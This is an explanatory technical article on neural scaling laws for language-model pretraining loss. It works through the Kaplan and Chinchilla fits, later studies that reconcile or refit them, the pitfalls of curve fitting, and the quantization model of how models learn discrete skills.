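# What neural scaling laws for pretraining loss do and do not reveal about the internal organisation of training

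## Pretraining loss, scale, and what happens during a training run

Neural scaling laws are formulas that give a language model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as a function of the model's size, the amount of training text and the computing power used in training. Researchers obtain them by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to their losses. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) presented the best-known early set, with some trends that held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The formulas have no terms for the inside of the network, for abilities such as grammar, arithmetic or factual recall, or for the order in which a network learns them. Researchers disagree about how much one can infer about these things from the formulas.

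AI forecasters care about pretraining loss because developers can estimate it before they build a model, and because it helps forecast how capable the model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Their interest grew in November 2026, when Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated from newly published OpenAI data that the loss of the company's models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

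### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, which turned the 16.2 billion words in their collection of web pages into 22.9 billion tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates how likely each entry in the vocabulary is to come next. Pretraining improves those estimates over a very large body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at every position, which is why the course slides of Vassar College (2025) class the procedure as self-supervised.

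To score the predictions, one looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". To use invented numbers, if a model gives "really" a probability of 0.02 after "I", then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1, the three losses are 3.91, 0.69 and 2.30 nats, and their average is 2.30. Raising e to the power of the average loss gives the perplexity, here 10, which means that the predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is therefore another name for the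 loss. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats, which is about where an untrained network starts.

Scaling laws usually concern the loss on held-out text, which developers exclude from the training data so that memorised passages cannot lower the measured loss. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million tokens. The loss also measures compression, because an ideal compressor that assigned probability p to a token would need a code of length −ln p for it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

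The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. If a model's total loss on a passage is 1,000 nats, its loss per token is 2.0 when the passage is split into 500 tokens and 2.5 when it is split into 400. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists different tokenizers and data sets among the reasons losses from different model families are hard to compare. The average also hides how well a model predicts individual tokens. A model that gave each of the three words above a probability of 0.1 would have the same loss of 2.30 nats as the model in the example, though it would be much better at the first word and much worse at the second.

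### What a training run consists of

A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations, and its weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in those operations. Nearly all the work on language-model scaling concerns one architecture, the transformer. A training run begins with random weights and changes them in small steps according to a rule that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write in its simplest form as

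θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after step t. The gradient ∇L holds one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Subtracting the gradient multiplied by a small learning rate η therefore moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Practical optimisers such as Adam also rescale the step for each weight.

Calculating the gradient over the entire data set at every step would take far too much computation, so each step uses a batch, a small sample of the text. According to *Pretraining*, Hewitt and Deas's lecture notes for Columbia University, developers fill a batch by joining documents with separator tokens and cutting the result into sequences of equal length, even where a cut falls in the middle of a document. They do this because padding short documents with blanks would waste computation. In the standard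 set-up of Kaplan and colleagues, a batch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about half a million tokens, and a run lasted 250,000 steps. A run therefore processed 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through their full training set.

The learning rate changes during the run according to a learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues raised the rate linearly for the first 3,000 steps and then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. Another common schedule holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. Large steps make fast early progress but keep the weights fluctuating, so the loss typically drops further as the steps shrink. A model halfway through a long run therefore differs from the final model of a run half as long, even though both have seen the same number of tokens.

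During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which can be loaded later and examined like any finished model. A training curve plots a single model's loss against steps or tokens. The training recipe consists of the architecture, data mixture, optimiser and schedule. A scaling law describes how loss changes with scale when the recipe stays the same or changes by a set rule. Pretraining comes before the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning turns the raw predictor into an assistant that solves problems and writes code, so pretraining loss does not depend on that stage.

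### Model size, data and compute

N is the number of parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens and their positions into vectors. Kaplan and colleagues left these tables out because the trends were much cleaner without them. For a standard transformer, N is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width (the length of the vector that passes from layer to layer). A network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 thus has about 1.47 billion parameters by this count.

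D is the number of training tokens. The size of the data set equals the number of tokens processed when a run passes over its data only once. A run that repeats data processes more tokens than the data set contains, and the compute it uses depends on the number processed.

C is the training compute, the total count of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of numbers). It follows from the other two by a short argument. To process one token, the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass that produces the prediction takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many, since at each layer it must work out how the loss depends on the layer's weights and also how it depends on the layer's inputs. That adds 4N. The sum is 6N per token, and over the whole run

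C ≈ 6ND

The estimate leaves out the part of the transformer's attention computation that grows with the length of the text in view. In the 48-layer network with 1,024 tokens in view, this part would add about 5% to the forward pass. Training that network on 131 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or thirteen days on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ per second. For a later model, Meta's Llama 3, Hewitt and Deas list up to 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some of the weights, so N in the formula has to be the number of weights that a token uses.

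### Power laws

A quantity L follows a power law in x if L = A/xᵃ, where the coefficient A sets the size of L and the exponent a sets how fast L falls. Multiplying x by some factor then always divides L by the same amount, wherever one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log A − a · log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is therefore a straight line.

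Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.076 for model size N, so doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. A model family that starts at 4.00 nats would go to 3.36, 2.82 and 2.37 with successive tenfold increases. The gains shrink in nats, from 0.64 to 0.54 to 0.45, but the natural logarithm of the loss drops by 0.175 each time. Halving the loss would require a model about 9,000 times as large.

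Almost any gently bending curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so the range of scales behind a straight-line fit matters as much as how closely the points lie to the line. The line also cannot keep falling forever, because text is not fully predictable even in principle. Many fits therefore add a constant, the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. In these fits, only the rest of the loss, called the reducible loss, follows the power law.

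### External and internal descriptions

A scaling law is an external description of training. It relates the loss to N, D and C without describing what happens inside the network. An internal description would cover what forms inside the network, when it forms, and by what process. Its subject could be features (patterns of activity that correspond to a property of the input, such as being in French), circuits (groups of weights that combine features to compute something), or skills, such as closing a bracket opened forty tokens earlier. Simon and colleagues compare the two kinds of research to physics and biology. In their account, aggregate statistics such as the loss are most likely to obey simple laws, while the study of features and circuits remains largely qualitative.

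They also reproduce a small experiment from 2019 in which the loss fell through two different kinds of internal change. A network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a fixed network with three, and the experimenters varied a constant that multiplied the learner's output. With the constant at 0.1, the weights of the 200 neurons grew and gathered around the three directions that the fixed network used. With the constant at 30, the weights barely moved, but many tiny changes together still lowered the loss. The networks were far simpler than a language model, and the two runs may not have ended at the same loss. Still, the fall in loss alone could not show whether the network had built new features or used the random ones it started with.

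Training can be observed at several levels of detail. The coarsest is the final losses of many runs, and scaling laws in N, D and C rest mainly on data of this sort. The next is the whole training curve of one run, which can have a point for every step, but each point is still an average over a great many tokens. If a network suddenly masters a pattern that governs one token in ten thousand, and its loss on those tokens drops by 3 nats, the curve falls by only 0.0003 nats, which is too little to notice. A smooth training curve therefore does not prove that learning inside the network was smooth.

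The finest level consists of measurements of the weights and activations of checkpoints. Activations are the numbers the network computes between receiving an input and making a prediction. One checkpoint of the 48-layer network above contains 1.47 billion weights and produces a new set of activations for each text it processes. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and that the difficulty lies in the complexity of what they find. In practice, however, access is uneven. AI companies seldom publish even the losses of their strongest models, as Kaplan acknowledges, and outsiders often have little other evidence of how those models learn.

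We could use the final losses of many runs to infer what happens in the weights and activations of checkpoints if only one internal process could produce a power law with the measured exponent. If many processes lead to the same curve, even a precise fit can't distinguish between them. Simon and colleagues report that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Most of the explanations they cite start from structure in the data, though they add that the architecture and the optimiser may matter too, and no existing theory can reliably predict the exponents of realistic models in advance.

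## What the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies measured

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that error fell as a power law in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. No theory had yet explained the exponents. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues and a 2022 study known as Chinchilla, after the model its team built to test it, became the standard references for language models. They gave different formulas for the loss and conflicting advice about how large a model to train. By 2024 other groups had traced most of the conflict to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and set up their optimiser, so an exponent that had seemed to be a property of learning depended partly on how the experiment was run.

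### Kaplan's laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained their transformers on WebText2, 20.3 million documents from web pages to which Reddit users had linked in posts with a score of at least 3. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the embedding tables, and the data sets held between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The team first varied one quantity at a time, with enough of everything else that only this quantity held the loss back, and fitted a power law to each set of results:

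L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

For the law in model size N, Kaplan et al. trained each network until its loss had nearly stopped falling. For the law in dataset size D, they trained a 36-layer network on subsets of WebText2 and ended each run when the loss on held-out text stopped improving. The law in compute C gives the best loss that any model size reached with a given amount of compute. They corrected this law for their fixed batch size, because smaller batches would have reached the same loss with less compute. They measured C in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). A tenfold increase in data multiplies the loss by 0.80, and a tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.89.

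The large numbers in the brackets depend on the tokenizer, and Kaplan and colleagues attached no fundamental meaning to them. None of the formulas contains an irreducible loss. The team knew there had to be one but saw no sign of it in the range they studied.

A further formula covers model size and data together:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c/N)^(a/b) + D_c/D ]^b

with a = 0.076, b = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. If D is unlimited, the second term in the bracket vanishes and the formula reduces to a power law in N. If N is unlimited, it reduces to a power law in D. Kaplan and colleagues wanted both of these properties, and they also wanted a change of tokenizer to do no more than rescale the loss. Their remaining requirement was that for large D the formula should expand in whole powers of 1/D, because overfitting ought to shrink in proportion to the variance of the data. They called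 this idea speculative, though it is what makes N and D enter the formula differently. The fit was excellent except for the smallest data sets of about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 steps. According to the formula, the penalty for too little data depends on N^0.74/D, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid it.

They also fitted the training curves themselves. For a network with N parameters after S steps,

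L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

where S is the number of steps that would have been enough with a very large batch. For a model with a billion parameters, the size term is 2.35 nats. The step term is 0.31 after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000, so the loss goes from 2.65 to 2.40. The same exponent of 0.76 served for all model sizes, which let the team extrapolate roughly from the early part of a curve to the end, and they suspected that it carried information about the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The fit used every step after the warmup and was poor near the beginning. Of all the formulas in the two studies, this one comes closest to describing what happens during a run, and it describes a run as a single smooth decline in an average over all tokens.

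The proportions of the network hardly affected its loss. A transformer with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Networks departed clearly from the trend only if they had fewer than two layers or extreme proportions, and the plot of loss against compute has a lump where the best network changes from one layer to two. Changing the architecture made more difference. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text strictly in sequence, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but were worse at predicting later ones.

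The finding by Kaplan and colleagues with the greatest practical effect was that, for a compute budget C, the optimal model size N grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as many tokens, and stopped well before the loss levels off. The number of steps would barely change, because larger batches would account for most of the extra tokens.

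### The Chinchilla study

Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice by training over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. No run used its whole data set even once, so D here is the number of tokens processed. In Kaplan's L(N, D), by contrast, D is the size of a data set that the network could train on many times.

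The Chinchilla team estimated the best split of compute between model size N and training tokens D in three ways. In the first, they trained each of a range of model sizes four times, with learning-rate schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16. They then smoothed the training curves and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 values of compute C. The best model size grew as C^0.50.

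In another method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, so larger models saw fewer tokens. At each budget, the final loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because small models lack capacity and large ones stop training too early. The paper fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, and the model size at the minimum grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

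Their third method was to fit one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They minimised the errors in the logarithm of the loss, using a measure called the Huber loss, which limits the influence of a few odd runs. To find the best split for a budget C, one replaces D with C/6N and sets the derivative with respect to N to zero, which gives

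a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

This stays true as C grows only if N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). The fitted values give exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D. All three methods therefore imply that N and D should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly three for ten times the compute.

The team repeated the valley method on two other data sets and found an exponent for N of 0.50 on C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub. They took this as a sign that the result does not depend on the data. That holds for the split, but the split depends only on the ratio of a to b. If a and b were both twice as large on code as on web text, the loss would fall much faster with scale, but the best split would be the same.

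The formula makes it easy to see why Gopher was too large. For its 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size term is 0.05 nats and the data term 0.25, so

L = 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Hoffmann and colleagues spent a similar amount of compute on Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term rises to 0.08, but its data term drops to 0.16, and the total is about 1.94. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts, though the team warned that some test text might have been in its larger training set. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. In a smaller comparison at 10²¹ operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size the new analysis recommended, beat one with 4.7 billion, the size Kaplan's rule recommended.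 However, Chinchilla and Gopher were the only pair compared at large scale. The best model size also seemed to grow more slowly at the highest budgets, so the new rule may still favour models that are too large.

Hoffmann and colleagues attached a meaning to each term of the formula. They split the loss of a trained network into three parts:

L = L(ideal) + [L(best N) − L(ideal)] + [L(trained) − L(best N)]

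E is the entropy of natural text, which is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities of the next token. The first bracket is the extra loss that even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters would have, which Hoffmann et al. identified with A/N^a. The second bracket is the additional loss from training on a limited sample for a limited number of steps, which they identified with B/D^b.

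The split is true of any network because the added quantities cancel. The substantive assumptions are that the first bracket follows a power law in N, and that the second follows a power law in D and doesn't depend on N. The team had some guidance from theory, which gave an exponent of 1/2 for the size term in two-layer networks and at most 1/2 for the data term, but both fitted exponents were lower. Neither bracket can be measured directly, because no one can train the best possible transformer of a given size. The data term also combines the effects of more data and more optimisation. A single pass cannot separate them, because at a given batch size every additional token also means more optimisation.

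### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the learning-rate schedule contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' preference for large models. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every run and taken losses from partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they had to. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of Kaplan's models had under 100 million parameters, while most of their own had over 500 million.

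Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a different cause for the discrepancy. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding tables out of N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. If a transformer keeps its proportions as it grows, the tables grow in proportion to its width and the rest of the network in proportion to the cube of its width. The tables therefore hold most of the parameters in very small networks and a very small share in large ones. In the Chinchilla models, the two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters each.

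Suppose that Chinchilla's formula is right for total parameters. In very small networks, the total grows only as the cube root of the non-embedding count, so the exponent a in the size term becomes a/3 when one counts only non-embedding parameters, as Kaplan did. The optimal non-embedding count N then grows with compute C as C^(b/(a/3+b)), which is C^0.75 if a and b are equal. For larger networks, the exponent eventually returns to about a half. The overall relationship is not a power law, but a straight line on a log-log plot fits it quite well over a limited range.

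Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to generate artificial losses for 20 model sizes across Kaplan's range, then analysed them by non-embedding parameters to see what Kaplan and colleagues would have found if the formula were true. The exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with a corrected set. They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 excluding embeddings. When they tuned the learning rate, changing the schedule moved the result only between 0.46 and 0.49.

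In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) redid Kaplan's experiment with over 900 training runs, using models of 5 to 901 million parameters and two sets of web text. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Their initial exponents were near 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues had before their batch-size correction lowered it to 0.73.

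| Set-up | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The last layer of a transformer converts the final vector into a score for each vocabulary entry. Leaving this layer out understates the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warmup, the initial 3,000 steps in which the learning rate rises, took 1.57 billion tokens in every run. For small models, this was about as many tokens as was optimal for the whole run, or more. They needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, so the best number of tokens rose slowly with the compute budget while the best model size rose quickly.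 The optimiser settings caused a similar problem because, with half a million tokens in each batch, small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues' own explanation accounted for little of the difference in this test. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and Porian and colleagues reached the Chinchilla value with a constant learning rate. Decay reduces the loss, and by more at larger budgets, but it has little effect on which model size is best.

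The faults that Porian and colleagues identified all matter less as models grow. The last layer becomes a negligible part of the model, a fixed warmup takes up a small part of the run, and the optimiser needs less careful tuning. The exponent of 0.73 therefore described Kaplan's runs accurately but was a poor guide to larger ones, and a theory of learning that derived it from first principles would have explained an artefact of how those runs were set up.

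### What was wrong with the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla paper had its own inconsistency. Its formula implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, yet the team trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of 245 runs from a figure in the paper, where the colour of each dot encodes the loss to within about 0.01 nats. They set aside five outliers that had very few tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the rest:

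L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The optimal parameter count N now grows as C^0.51, where C is training compute, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. The data exponent is 0.37, compared with Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of 0.28.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in the original analysis. The first was rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The second was that the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed. This early stopping also explains the very narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 that the team gave for the exponent of the optimal N. The team computed it by refitting the formula to random subsets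 of their runs, and each refit stopped almost where it started. A valid interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

For Gopher and Chinchilla, the two sets of constants give these losses in nats (the original set in its rounded form):

| Model and fit | Irreducible loss | Size term | Data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, original | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
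| Gopher, refit | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla, original | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by no more than 0.04 nats, but the contribution of each term changes a great deal. With the original constants, two thirds of Chinchilla's reducible loss comes from limited data. With the new ones, the share is just under half, and much of the loss previously attributed to limited data is now attributed to the entropy of text. Some of the refitted constants are still very uncertain. One coefficient is estimated at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. We can therefore know a model's loss quite precisely and still be unsure how much of it comes from each cause.

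### How the irreducible loss changes the exponent

The refit raised the irreducible loss and the data exponent together. The two tend to move in the same direction because a higher irreducible loss leaves a smaller reducible part, so the same measured drop in loss is a larger fraction of it. To use invented numbers, suppose that a tenfold increase in scale lowers the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 nats. If the irreducible loss is 1.8, the reducible part has halved from 0.4 to 0.2, and the exponent is 0.30. If it is 1.7, the reducible part has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, and the exponent is 0.22. With no irreducible loss, the exponent is 0.04.

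For this reason one can't directly compare Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size with Chinchilla's 0.34. Kaplan's describes the total loss and Chinchilla's only the reducible part. To put them on the same footing, take Chinchilla's formula with unlimited data, so that L = E + A/N^a, and calculate the slope of the total loss on a log-log plot:

slope = a · (A/N^a) / (E + A/N^a)

The slopes here omit the minus sign. At 10⁸ parameters, A/N^a is 0.77 nats, or 31% of the total loss, and the slope is 0.11. At 10⁹ parameters, A/N^a is 0.35 nats, or 17% of the total, and the slope is 0.06. The slope equals Kaplan's 0.076 at roughly 400 million parameters. This match is only an illustration, because the two studies used different texts, tokenizers and ways of counting parameters, but it shows that a curve with an irreducible loss and an exponent of 0.34 can look like a power law with an exponent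 near 0.08 over the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

Pearce and Song made the same comparison for compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.057 before their batch-size correction. Chinchilla's formula gives 0.155 for the reducible loss with the original constants and 0.178 with the refit. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula to artificial losses generated from Chinchilla's, they got 0.066 and 0.069, so most of the roughly threefold gap came from the choice of formula, the range of model sizes and how parameters were counted. Kaplan's simpler formula also fitted these losses well at small scale, which may be why Kaplan and colleagues saw no need for another term.

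Anyone who proposes a theory of scaling exponents therefore has to say whether it concerns the total loss or the reducible loss. Tests of a theory about the reducible loss depend on the value of E, which comes from extrapolating the loss to infinite N and D. Correctly rerunning the fitting program changed the best-known estimate of E by 0.12 nats.

### Recent advice on fitting

Many published scaling laws omit details needed to check them. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers, of which 45 gave a numerical law and only 19 included the analysis code. Twenty-three did not describe how the researchers had optimised the fit. Most of the papers that gave the number of data points had fewer than 50. The survey's reporting checklist includes the formula, the method of counting parameters and operations, the choice of checkpoints, and the starting values for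 the fit. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters and all compute, and including an irreducible loss when relating loss to compute. Li and colleagues add that researchers who only want the best ratio of tokens to parameters often do better to fit that ratio directly, because a formula for the loss has more constants to estimate.

The choice of runs matters as much as the fitting. If every model in a study trains on 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and Chinchilla's formula becomes

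L = E + A/N^a + (B/20^b)/N^b

When a and b are nearly equal, as in the refit, and every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the last two terms have almost the same shape, so the losses are enough to estimate little more than their sum. Such runs can be used to predict the loss of a larger model with the same ratio, but not to work out how much of the loss is due to model size and how much to data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests formulas fitted to runs with a single ratio. On runs with other ratios, the average R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) was 0.78 for Chinchilla's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's joint formula.

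*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) summarises 2024 guidance by Choshen and colleagues on fitting scaling laws. They recommend using losses from intermediate checkpoints as well as finished models, and favour models similar in size to the one whose loss is being predicted. They also warn that losses vary with the random seed, so several small models can be more useful than one large one. Checkpoint losses need some care because they also depend on the learning-rate schedule.

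A close fit to the available runs is not enough either. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises testing the formula on some larger runs left out of the fit and looking for patterns in the errors. For example, a formula that consistently predicts too high a loss for small models and too low a loss for large ones may be missing a change of regime or an effect of the optimiser.

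*Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with one that keeps its exponents but lets N and D interact, as they do in Kaplan's joint law. On one large collection of runs, R² was 0.995 for Chinchilla's formula and 0.998 for the alternative, but on models larger than those in the fit, their errors were 1.48 and 0.47 respectively. If N and D do interact, the loss can't be split cleanly into a part due to model size and a part due to data.

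Even with a fixed formula, very different constants can fit the same runs about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the usual Chinchilla procedure to four published collections of runs, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. They then searched for other constants that fitted each collection at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this was due to poor optimisation, since the usual procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the smallest possible. But on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

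Mlodozeniec and Frei propose searching the whole space of constants systematically. They divide it into boxes and calculate the smallest fitting error that any constants in each box could achieve. They discard the boxes that cannot contain a good fit and subdivide the rest. In an example with one scale variable, the good fits formed a long, curved region in which the irreducible loss, the coefficient and the exponent all varied. The corresponding curves nearly coincided over the measured range and spread apart beyond it. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend that forecasts account for the full range of near-optimal fits, since a fitting program's starting values alone can determine which one it returns.

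## The view that the power law comes from the data

Different constants can fit the same losses, but the general shape of the curve recurs across many kinds of data and network. One explanation is that the data contains the power law. In text, a few patterns are very common and a huge number are rare. If networks learn the common patterns first, the remaining loss comes from rarer patterns they have not yet learned, and it shrinks at a rate that depends on how steeply pattern frequency falls. The exponent would then be a property of the text, and one could infer from a scaling law that networks learn common patterns before rare ones.

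Some evidence about architecture fits this view. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, point out that LSTMs and transformers improve with size at similar rates over a large range, with losses that differ by a constant factor. On a log-log plot, their lines have nearly the same slope but different heights.

### Discrete skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text breaks down into a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Continuing a numbered sequence could be one, and recalling a particular fact another. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the kth quantum helps with a fraction of tokens

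p(k) = k^−(1+a) / Z

where Z makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose also that each token depends on only one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on the token from h to g. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L = g + (h − g) · Σ p(k), summed over all k > n

The sum covers the quanta the network still lacks. For large n, it is approximately the integral of k^−(1+a) from n to infinity, which is n^−a / a. The reducible loss therefore falls as n^−a.

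The scaling exponents depend on what limits n. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for model size is a. For data, suppose a network needs to see a fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it. A data set of D tokens contains about D · p(k) examples of the kth quantum, so the rarest one the network can learn has rank n proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). Putting this into n^−a gives a data exponent of a/(1+a). The exponent for training steps is the same if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

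Let a be 0.5, and let a token cost 2 nats if the network lacks the right quantum and nothing if it has it. If the first quantum takes 100 steps to learn, the kth takes 100 · k^1.5:

| Quanta learned | Steps | Average loss (nats) | Drop from the latest quantum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 0.47 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.153 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 million | 0.048 | 0.00002 |

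Learning a quantum removes the full 2 nats, in a single step, from the loss on the tokens that need it. After 100,000 steps, however, the model learns a new quantum only about every 1,500 steps, and each one lowers the average loss by less than a thousandth of a nat, so a plot of the average looks smooth. Increasing the number of quanta from 10 to 100 multiplies the loss by about 0.32, and so does increasing it from 100 to 1,000, which matches a power law with exponent 0.5. The exponent is 0.33 when the loss is plotted against training steps instead.

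Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a task built to have the structure the theory assumes. Each input named one of 500 subtasks and contained 100 random bits, and the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with a = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. The frequencies alone did not determine how fast the loss fell, because learning time rose less steeply with rarity than the theory assumes.

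### Looking for the skills in language models

The same team measured the loss on each of about 10 million test tokens for models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. This is consistent with the theory if most tokens draw on many quanta at once. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and say that universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They had only one run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

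To look for individual quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted almost perfectly and computed the gradient of the loss for each. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the assumption that such predictions rely on the same part of the network. Many groups made sense, such as one that contained the next number in various sequences. If the theory is right, the group sizes should follow the same power law as the quanta. The exponent for model size in Pythia was 0.083, which implies a slope of −1.08 in a plot of group size against rank. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

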